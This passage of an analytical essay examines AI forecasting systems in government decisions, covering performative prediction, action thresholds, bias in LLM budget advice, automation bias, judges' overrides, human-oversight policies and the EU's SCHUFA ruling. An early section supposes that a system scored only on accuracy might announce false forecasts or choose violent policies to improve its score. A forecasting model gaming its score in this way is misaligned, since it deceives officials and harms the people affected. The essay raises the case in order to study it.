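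Performativity also distorts the data that systems learn from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the pattern of events caused by using the model. Suppose a government acts on every serious coup warning and usually prevents the coup. Most of the warnings will then look like false alarms in the record. If developers retrain the system on that record, it will learn that unpaid soldiers and dismissed generals do not signal a coup, and it may not give the next warning. To avoid this, the government could ask for the probability of a coup *if it does nothing*. But that is a causal forecast, and nobody can score it when the government does act.

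### Rewarding accuracy in a system that can act

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they cannot influence the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models one kind of influence with a simple formula. If the probability was *p* before the forecast and the forecaster announces *f*, the probability becomes

α*f* + (1 − α)*p*

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people follow the forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a run on a bank and α is one half. A system that announces 60% leaves the chance at 60% and expects a Brier score of 0.24. A system that announces 100% frightens depositors, raises the chance to 80%, and expects a score of 0.20, which is better. It has lied, made a bank run more likely, and improved its record.

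The incentive is stronger for a system that can choose policies as well as forecast their results. For an event with probability *p*, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. This score is highest when *p* is 50% and falls towards zero as the event becomes impossible or certain. If such a system had to respond to a protest, negotiating might leave a 30% chance of violence, for an expected score of 0.21, while sending in troops might make violence 97% certain, for an expected score of 0.03. A system that optimised only for accuracy would send in the troops. It would not be selecting for harm to the protesters, because a policy that left only a 3% chance of violence would have the same expected score.

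This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that existing forecasting systems behave this way. Training a system on past questions doesn't teach it to influence outcomes, because those outcomes have already happened. The danger grows if developers keep training a system on live events while officials act on its forecasts, and it is greatest if the system acts by itself. A government could reduce the danger by scoring the system only on events that neither its forecasts nor its actions can affect, but this would leave out the events that the government most wants to influence.

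## What separates a forecast, a recommendation and a decision

Suppose the foreign minister's forecasting system has none of these faults and gives her accurate causal forecasts. The chance of a coup is 30% if she does nothing, 22% if she sends a mediator and 18% if she backs the president in public. She still can't work out what to do from these forecasts alone. Backing the president reduces the risk most, but he may be a tyrant, and her government would share the blame for what he did next.

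To get from a forecast to an action, a minister needs a goal, such as preventing a coup, protecting her own citizens in the country or staying on good terms with whoever wins. She also needs a view of how bad each outcome would be, and from that a probability at which the risk justifies the downsides of acting. An adviser who adds all this to the forecast has made a recommendation, such as "send the mediator". It becomes a decision only when someone with the power to commit the government sends him. That power comes with the office and doesn't depend on good judgement, so even the best analyst in the ministry can't make the decision.

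### The action threshold

The simplest case is a town with a forecast flood probability of *p*. Evacuating it costs *C*, whether or not it floods. If people stay and it floods, the town suffers a loss *L* that evacuation would have prevented.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, sets out the standard way to combine probabilities with values. For each option, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the best total. His example is skating on a frozen lake. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and who dislikes a soaking exactly as much as he enjoys an afternoon's skating, should skate. For the town, evacuating costs *C* for certain and staying has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Evacuating is therefore the cheaper option when *C* < *p* × *L*, or

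*p* > *C* / *L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. If an evacuation costs 10 million and would prevent a loss of 200 million, the threshold is 5%. An official who values the same loss at 400 million has a threshold of 2.5%. A forecast of 4% then supports opposite decisions:

| | Loss valued at 200 million | Loss valued at 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 5% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss from staying, at 4% | 8 million | 16 million |
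| Cost of evacuating | 10 million | 10 million |
| Cheaper option | Stay | Evacuate |

The two officials agree on the forecast for the river. They may disagree about what to do because one of them puts a higher value on a human life, or counts the misery of losing a home as well as the price of the house. Further study of the river can't resolve that difference, but a better forecast could still lead them to the same decision. They would agree on what to do if the probability turned out to be 1% or 10%, because their values lead to different choices only when the forecast is between 2.5% and 5%.

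A low threshold also means many false alarms. If an official evacuates people whenever the forecast is just over 5%, about nineteen in twenty of those evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. The official will have applied the formula correctly each time, but voters may still see the evacuations as mistakes.

The formula assumes that evacuation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share *e*, the threshold becomes *C*/(*e* × *L*), so an evacuation that prevents half the loss is justified only if the chance of flooding is at least 10%, rather than 5%. Estimating *e* means forecasting what a policy would achieve, with all the difficulties of causal forecasts. The formula also adds up costs and losses as if they fell on one person, although the national treasury may pay for the buses and the poorest residents may live nearest the water.

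Not everyone accepts that expected cost is the right thing to minimise. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Evacuating wastes 10 million at worst, while staying could lose 200 million, so following his rule would mean evacuating the town whenever a flood was possible, however unlikely. Jeffrey calls this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", but he concedes that maximum caution is sometimes right and says that nobody has explained when. The decision therefore also depends on how cautious to be, which the 4% forecast doesn't determine.

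### Whether stating a finding already takes a value judgement

This suggests a division of labour in which the forecaster supplies *p* and officials supply *C* and *L*. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether an adviser can supply only *p*.

Inductive risk is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that this risk forces scientists to make value judgments. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the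 Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Rudner's argument was that justifying a scientific idea involves a value judgement, which was awkward for people who hoped to keep values out of science. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers had conceded that values and culture influence how scientists come upon their ideas, but had held that those ideas should be justified by reason and evidence alone.

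His point applies to some advice that governments get. A hydrologist who sees a 4% chance and announces that the town is safe has used a threshold above 4%. That choice belonged to the mayor, who may never learn that it was made for her.

Jeffrey replied that the scientist should neither accept nor reject the hypothesis. If tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, that probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to give it to pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to give it to children. A scientist who declares the vaccine "safe" or "unsafe" will therefore serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

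Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 4% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 4%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it looked nothing like real science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached.

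AI forecasting systems do much of what Jeffrey wanted. They put probabilities on events for a few dollars each, and their calibration can be checked afterwards, which gives officials a reason to use the numbers even without a settled theory of probability. A modest part of Rudner's objection remains, because a forecast of 4% is what the software had reached when it stopped reading, and whether five minutes and twenty web pages are enough depends on the stakes. They are probably enough for a bet on an election. If a town is at risk and the threshold is 5%, it would be foolish not to pay for a few more runs to see whether they also come out below 5%. But officials can judge for themselves whether the software has done enough, if the supplier tells them how much work went into the number and how far the runs disagreed. Jeffrey's reply therefore seems to me to hold for the number itself.

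### Choosing the question, the outcome and the wording

But somebody has to choose which question to forecast. Rudner reports that philosophers of his day set this choice aside as "extra-scientific", because a scientist picks a problem before the scientific work begins. In government, choosing the question is a form of power, much like setting the agenda for a meeting. If the minister's office asks every morning about a coup and never about a famine in the same country, she won't receive a forecast of the famine, however accurate the coup forecasts are.

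Forecasters also have to choose an outcome they can count, which is often a stand-in for what people care about. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe ImpactPro, an American product that helps to decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. It is meant to identify need, but it predicts the cost of care. Patients with poor access to doctors cost less, so the software can underrate how ill they are. A ministry that measured unrest by arrests would have a similar problem, since arrests also depend on how many police officers turn up.

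The wording of a forecast can change the impression it gives without changing the facts. A 4% chance of a flood each year is also a 34% chance of at least one flood in ten years, if the years are independent. Someone who would wait after hearing the first figure might build a flood wall after hearing the second. Many advisers also have to turn numbers into words or colours, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by looking at how advisers must communicate their results. For example, if a warning scale turns from green to amber at 5%, whoever designed the scale has chosen a threshold for every town that uses it.

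Reporting only a probability therefore keeps one important value judgement away from the forecaster, but leaves several others. Officials could make most of these openly, by publishing the questions they ask and their reasons for the outcomes they choose. They are less likely to do so if they think the forecast is purely technical.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Some governments and companies let a prediction determine the decision. Wang and colleagues call this predictive optimisation when a system uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and the decision is about that same individual. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or uses software that imitates past admissions officers.

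Letting a prediction decide is attractive because officials no longer have to argue about the rule. They choose an outcome, and whatever predicts it most accurately becomes the policy. Wang and colleagues think the political choices are still there but harder to see. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents. Neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to be allowed to drive. Some families move house to improve their scores, and teenagers who are refused can't find out why.

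Wang and colleagues list seven flaws in predictive optimisation. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the measured outcome may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, and the training data may not resemble the people to whom the system is applied. Social outcomes are hard to predict, errors may fall more heavily on some groups, people can't easily contest the result, and they learn to game the system. The researchers examined eight systems in use, including COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants before trial, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before using them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. They called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" in a 2023 draft, but wrote in the abstract published in 2024 that it fails on its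 own terms.

The count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. Some of it comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own reasoning, and they chose the eight cases because they were consequential and well documented. Several of the flaws also affect the alternatives. Parents move house to get into a school's catchment area, a simple rule that involves no machine learning, and judges are hard to predict and harder to audit. But a simple rule has the advantage that people can argue about it. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American health workers were among the first to get them, partly because they were at risk and partly because people felt they had earned it. A ranking by predicted risk of death would leave out the second reason.

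Coup and flood forecasts fall outside the definition because they aren't about individuals. The objections about contesting a score and about unequal errors between groups mostly concern individuals, but those about stand-ins, unrepresentative data and the gap between prediction and decision also apply to foreign policy.

### The case for prediction policy problems

The economists Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, make the opposing case. A policymaker who is considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. One who is considering an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. They argue that many policy problems are like the umbrella, and that economists have neglected them. If π is the payoff, *X* the policy and *Y* the outcome, the gain from a little more of the policy is

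dπ/d*X* = ∂π/∂*X* + (∂π/∂*Y* × ∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The first term is the policy's direct benefit, which depends on what *Y* turns out to be, so calculating it requires a prediction of *Y*. The second is the benefit of changing *Y*, and to calculate that we need an estimate of the policy's causal effect on *Y*. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so in that case the second term is zero.

Their main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so patients who die within the year gain little from it. They used American insurance records to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

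That means nearly four people would have to wait for each futile operation avoided, and Wang and colleagues doubt that patients would accept it. They also object that the method predicts who will die, not who will benefit most, and that patients differ in how much risk they would take to walk without pain. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this by checking signs of need, such as visits to the doctor for joint pain, which did not vary significantly with the predicted risk of death. Choosing a cut-off is still a value judgement about how many people may wait in pain to spare one person a futile operation. Of the riskiest 2%, 42% died in the period, against 24% of the riskiest 10%, and the same predictions could be used with either cut-off.

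Wang and colleagues say they found no real problem in which causal modelling was unnecessary. That seems too strong as a general rule for governments. Evacuating a town doesn't affect the river, so officials who know roughly what an evacuation achieves mostly need a flood forecast. In foreign policy, fewer actions leave the forecast event unaffected. Sending a mediator is meant to change the chance of a coup. Even bringing embassy families home, which looks like a precaution, may lead wavering officers to think that the president's allies have given up on him.

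The gains from better prediction may still be large. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges' decisions, that machine predictions could reduce every category of crime while reducing the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail. But they add that such gains depend on specifying the payoffs and the link between prediction and decision. The 2015 paper assumes that the policymaker knows the payoff function. In politics, people often disagree about the payoffs, like the two officials who valued the same flood at 200 and 400 million.

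### What language models recommend when nobody sets the goal

A system can report a probability without assigning payoffs to the outcomes, but it needs payoffs to make a recommendation, and if the user doesn't supply them the system will in effect supply its own. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Their prompt gave the total and described each country's main problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain. Running it six times for each model and country produced 48 budgets. The last column below shows what each area would get if a model spread the money evenly over the 72 items on the form.

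| Area | Average of the four models | Approximate actual spending | Even split over 72 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 15% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% | 10% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the pattern reflects public debate, which focuses more on housing than on pensions. They may be right, but the form probably had some influence too. It listed seven items under housing and only five under pensions, and the models' figures for housing and employment are close to an even split. If so, the people who designed the form influenced the budget. Actual spending isn't the right answer either, since it reflects decades of pension promises, and plenty of Spaniards would like more spent on housing.

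The differences between the models are more informative because all four got the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 25.6% of the Spanish budget to pensions and GPT-4o gave 7.9%. On a budget of $390 billion, the gap is about $69 billion a year, so if a finance ministry followed such advice, its choice of supplier would also determine its pensions policy. The supplier's nationality would be a poor guide to the advice, since the two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. A model's advice can also vary between runs. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7% to 24%.

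The samples are small, and the models are no longer the newest. The significance tests are doubtful, because the paper reports a statistic of 555 for a comparison of two groups of six runs, where the maximum possible is 36. The averages are a better guide, and a gap as wide as the one on pensions is unlikely to be chance.

To test for political leanings directly, David Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 language models in a 2024 study summarised by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán. The models that companies had tuned to follow instructions and please human raters leaned left, while the untuned ones didn't answer consistently. The budgets don't fit neatly with that result, because few left-wing parties propose cutting pensions by two thirds. Leanings may also have changed since 2024, so a ministry would have to test the model it plans to use.

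Political leanings do more harm in recommendations than in forecasts, because nobody can score a recommendation against events. If a model's bias leads it to overrate one party's chances, its Brier score will worsen over enough elections, but no event can show that pensions should have had 25% of the budget. Human advisers have leanings too, but a finance minister's are usually public, and voters can remove her. Stating the goal and how to weigh competing aims in the prompt is a partial remedy, because it leaves less room for the model's own leanings.

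### Four roles for a forecasting system

How much power a forecasting system has depends on how many of these steps a government hands over to it. Suppose the flood forecast rises to 6%, in a town with a threshold of 5%. The system could have any of four roles:

| Role | What the system does | What the mayor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports a 6% chance of flooding | Choose a threshold, then decide |
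| Recommends | Advises her to evacuate | Accept or reject the advice |
| Acts unless stopped | Schedules the evacuation order for noon | Cancel it before noon |
| Acts alone | Issues the order at once | Deal with the results |

Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, would keep AI near the top of this table, supporting policymakers' judgement rather than replacing it. She also prefers exploring several possible futures to predicting one, because a single prediction can make the future look fixed. That is good advice for a ministry planning ten years ahead, but less useful to a mayor facing an imminent flood.

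A system that makes recommendations has to apply a threshold, so the mayor needs to know which one and why. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a test for such advice: the adviser must give a justification that convinces the people being advised, and must actively look for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The second condition matters because a persuasive adviser could meet the first with a bad argument. For the flood, the supplier would have to look for objections, such as the risk that frail patients die while being moved. In practice, advice can amount to a decision if officials nearly always follow it.

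When the system acts unless stopped, the mayor's silence counts as consent, so the evacuation goes ahead even if she is asleep or the telephone network is down. She can only veto it before a deadline, and the shorter the deadline, the less useful the veto. Five minutes' notice at three in the morning is hardly different from none. But this arrangement also protects the town against a mayor who is slow to decide, which is one reason some disaster-relief programmes fix their thresholds in advance.

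Even a system that acts alone applies values that people gave it. Somebody chose the outcome to predict, valued the loss and set the threshold, perhaps years earlier and perhaps at the supplier. Wang and colleagues point out that government agencies often don't realise they are delegating policy to developers when they buy automated decision systems. If the town's software arrived with the threshold already set at 5%, an engineer may have decided how much the town was worth without anyone in the town hall noticing.

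## When advice becomes the decision in practice

A mayor whose flood software only makes recommendations can legally ignore them. But suppose she has followed every one for three years, and would have done so even if the software had recommended the opposite. In practice, the software then makes the decisions and she signs them, although the town's rules haven't changed.

How often officials follow advice is a poor guide to whether the advice has become the decision. Two officials might each handle 100 flood warnings and follow the software's recommendation in 95 of them. The first studies the river gauges before she opens the forecast. She already agrees with it in 85 cases, changes her mind because of it in 10, and overrules it in 5. The second forms no view of his own and overrules the software only when an evacuation would disrupt a public event. If a fault reversed the recommendations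 for a week, the first official would probably notice, but the second would follow them and evacuate towns that were not at risk.

A better test is whether a different recommendation, on the same facts, would have led to a different decision. For estimates of probability, psychologists who study advice use a simple measure called the weight of advice:

Weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

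A foreign minister puts the chance of a coup at 10%, reads a forecast of 30% and settles on 28%. She has moved 18 of the 20 percentage points towards the forecast, so she has given it a weight of 0.9. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the forecast, and 1 means that she adopted it. If her threshold for sending a mediator is 20%, the forecast has changed what she does. One high weight is not a concern, since the system may draw on more information than she has. But if the weight is close to 1 on every question, including those where she has relevant information that the system lacks, she is no longer contributing much. Calculating the weight requires a record of her estimate from before she saw the forecast.

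### What a recommendation adds to a number

Kentucky's bail system came close to testing how a recommendation affects judges' decisions. Judges setting bail, the terms on which a defendant goes free before trial, already saw an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant would misbehave. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, explains that from June 2011 they also saw a recommendation, but only if the risk score was below a cut-off. Judges could therefore see a recommendation for one defendant and not for another with nearly the same score.

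Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient with 30 out of 100 such defendants, they would be lenient with 39 to 42 after the recommendation. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) emphasises that adding recommendations changed decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. A likely reason is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake, which fits Albright's results.

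So it matters whether the mayor's screen shows "6%" or "6%: evacuate". If a government wants its officials to make the decision, it may do better to buy forecasts without recommendations. But the Kentucky advice did not decide the cases by itself. In the example above, judges would still have refused leniency to more than half of the defendants.

### Automation bias, selective adherence and algorithm aversion

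Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence gives good reason to doubt it. For example, a mayor shows automation bias if she orders an evacuation because of a 90% forecast while her engineer is telling her that the sensor behind it is broken.

Dutch experiments tested for automation bias by giving members of the public a prediction of a schoolteacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias in this sense. But the comparison can't rule out that people trusted both too much. If so, a ministry that replaced its analysts with software might be no worse off, but its minister would still defer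 too easily to the advice.

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes. A second Dutch experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the advice, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they did not find this pattern. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually careful.

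Police officers behaved more like the public. *'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation made no difference to their trust. Experienced officers may therefore catch the software's errors, but the software will not correct officers whose intuition is wrong.

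Selective adherence seems a more serious risk than automation bias at the top of government, where people usually have a view before they see the forecast. A minister who wants to back the president may accept a low coup forecast at once and send a high one back for more work. The forecasts would then have little influence on her policy, but she could still cite them in parliament.

Unfairness can also arise when some officials follow advice more than others. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) reports that some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This could happen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike, provided that the judges who ignored lenient advice had more Black defendants.

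Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people are reluctant to use an algorithm even though it does better than the alternative. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Political forecasts are likely to provoke this reaction. A mayor with a low threshold for acting on flood forecasts will see many false alarms and may stop using the software after the third. That would be a mistake unless she has a better way of predicting floods.

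In later experiments, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A ministry could make officials more willing to use a system by letting them change its numbers, but it would have to check whether the changes improved the forecasts.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Overruling correct advice on a yes-or-no question produces a mistake, and overruling incorrect advice corrects one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an official's overrides help only if the software is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. This is difficult when the software is usually right. Suppose it is right in 80 cases out of 100 and she overrules it in 20:

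| How well she picks the 20 cases | Errors she corrects | Good advice she overturns | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Twice as well as chance | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| Well enough to break even | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Four times as well as chance | 16 | 4 | 92 |

Even an official skilled enough to spot the software's errors twice as well as chance would make better decisions if she always followed it.

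The standard is lower if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A mayor who evacuates ten times against the software's advice, at 10 million each time, and is right once may have spent 100 million to save 200 million. She would score only one out of ten in an audit that counted just right and wrong overrides.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges do when they override an algorithm's recommendations. The data cover bail decisions in one American city from October 2016 onwards, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed new statistical methods to estimate it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they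 overrode it at their own discretion, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Some people therefore have useful knowledge that the software lacks, and a rule against all overrides would waste it. Results also differ between fields. Some evidence suggests that American child-welfare caseworkers improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities when they overrule risk scores. In principle, a court could work out which judges are good at overriding and let only them do it. This would be much harder with ministers, who keep their power to decide even if they score badly.

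Human input also lowered accuracy in a test on business forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter would raise the most. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, to produce a full ranking. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers recruited online and to three investors with MBAs.

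They scored each ranking by its correlation with the final result, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best human scored 0.45. Combining these two rankings gave 0.67, better than the human but worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which an organisation makes the result worse by adding a human check to a system that already predicts much better than people do.

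The result is weaker evidence against overrides than it first appears. Nobody in the study overrode a forecast, because the researchers merged finished rankings. The investor never saw the model's forecast and could not choose when to disagree with it. The investors and models also worked from the same standard summaries, which excluded the best reason for an override, that the human has information the model lacks. The researchers could identify the best model only after the results were in. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the order of the models was only moderately similar (a correlation of about 0.54), so a company choosing a model in advance might not have picked the best one.

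Which forecaster does best also depends on how the forecasts are scored. The best investor ranked the projects better overall than the managers, whose pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19. But the managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the investor's top five raised 50% as much. Similarly, a foreign ministry may care more about identifying the one ally that will have a coup than about ranking the other thirty correctly.

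Decisions about bail and start-up funding differ greatly from those a minister makes. A judge decides many similar cases on standard information and can often find out within months how a released defendant behaved. A minister faces a few unusual cases, sometimes with secret information that the system lacks, and other governments react to what she does. Csaszar and colleagues say that forecasts involving such reactions, or longer periods, still need testing. Secret information can give a minister a better reason than a judge has to override a forecast, but she has much less opportunity to learn whether her overrides help. The studies show that we can't assume a human check is beneficial, but none of them tested ministers or their senior advisers, so they can't show how often a minister's overrides would help.

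The closest of these results to politics comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), which studied judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the advice more, but not use it more effectively. Politicians face elections too, so a government shouldn't assume that publicity alone will make its ministers use forecasts well.

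### The case against relying on human oversight

Governments that want to keep a human in charge therefore face a dilemma. Officials who freely override the system may make worse decisions, but if they nearly always accept its advice, their control is only nominal.

Many governments have dealt with this by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Overseers also often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, Green said in remarks reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green*. His review also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the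 promise of a human check reassures the public without fixing the problems.

Forecasts that are easy to produce could make that worse. If a ministry requests forecasts about every ally each morning, and each comes with about 200 sources, nobody will check more than a handful.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that governments have mostly organised it badly. Green himself discusses possible improvements, such as requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override. This would discourage overrides based on a vague feeling and leave a record of why the official disagreed. But it would also make following the advice easier than overriding it, especially for officials with heavy caseloads, so a check that was already weak could become automatic approval. A ministry could reduce that risk by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials accepted the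 advice. The most useful reason for an override would be a specific fact that the system lacked, such as an informer's report. Someone could then rerun the forecast with that fact, if security rules allow it.

Another remedy Green considers is for officials to record their own judgement before they see the forecast. This forces them to form a view and provides the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. If the mayor's written judgement differs from the forecast, there is clearly something to look into, though she may also stick to her judgement to avoid admitting that she was wrong. Officials may not have time to do this in a flood, but when they prepare a decision about an alliance over weeks, they can easily spare an hour to write down probabilities. This seems the most promising of the remedies, although it would need testing on the officials who would use it.

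Auditing overrides would show whether they improve decisions, provided there are enough of them. Suppose a minister overrides the system ten times a year. If her overrides are right half the time, and so do no good overall, she has a 17% chance of being right in at least seven of the ten. If they are right 70% of the time, she has a 15% chance of being right in five or fewer. One year's record could easily mislead, and for many foreign-policy decisions nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. Audits work better for tax inspections, bail and benefits, where there are thousands of similar cases.

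Ministries could also test their officials by planting errors in forecasts, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. An official who accepted a forecast based on last year's cabinet list would fail. The tests would have to be run in exercises, because a false coup forecast in a live system would be dangerous.

None of this fully answers Green. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit its case for public review. This is reasonable for routine decisions, where agencies can run trials. A foreign ministry can't run a trial on coups, so it would have to rely on exercises and on results from other fields.

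### When EU law treats a forecast as a decision

European law has a test for when a prediction counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having software produce a score and a person sign the decision.

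The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with such an arrangement in the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan and sold this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and explained the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

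In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that argument. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that the calculation is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the referring German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

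The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The court left it to the German judges to check whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

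Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could therefore be an automated decision when one customer uses it and only information when another does, and the supplier can't tell which from its own software. The court set no percentage for "strongly". "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but it is less clear whether advice with a moderate effect, like the recommendations in Kentucky, would be. The finding also concerns how often banks refused applicants with poor scores, which is weaker evidence of influence than testing what the banks would have done with different scores.

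One of the main safeguards is the right to obtain human intervention, but if Green is right about human overseers, this may not achieve much. The accompanying rights to express one's point of view and to contest the decision may be more useful to someone like OQ, because she knows her own circumstances and can point out a debt that isn't hers.

In government, the ruling applies only to forecasts that use personal data to evaluate individuals. Suppose a visa office buys a system that predicts whether each applicant will overstay, and refuses nearly everyone with a risk above 35%. The score could then count as an automated decision, even if an officer signs every refusal. Suppose instead that the foreign minister suspends aid to an ally because the system gives a 30% chance of a coup. Article 22 does not apply, even if she followed the forecast without question and her decision affects millions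 of people, because the system has not used personal data to evaluate any of them. The same is true of a curfew based on a forecast for a whole city.

This limit follows from the purpose of the law. The CJEU describes Article 22 as protecting individuals against the particular risks of processing their personal data, including discrimination and errors in that data. A loan applicant faces those risks, but they are largely absent from a forecast of interest rates. It would also be hard to extend the right to general policy. If everyone affected by a budget could demand human intervention in the forecast behind it, the finance ministry would have little time for other work. People can challenge general policy through elections, parliaments and the courts, but these don't usually reveal whether a minister made a decision or only approved one. The SCHUFA test is meant to settle that question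 in cases about individuals.

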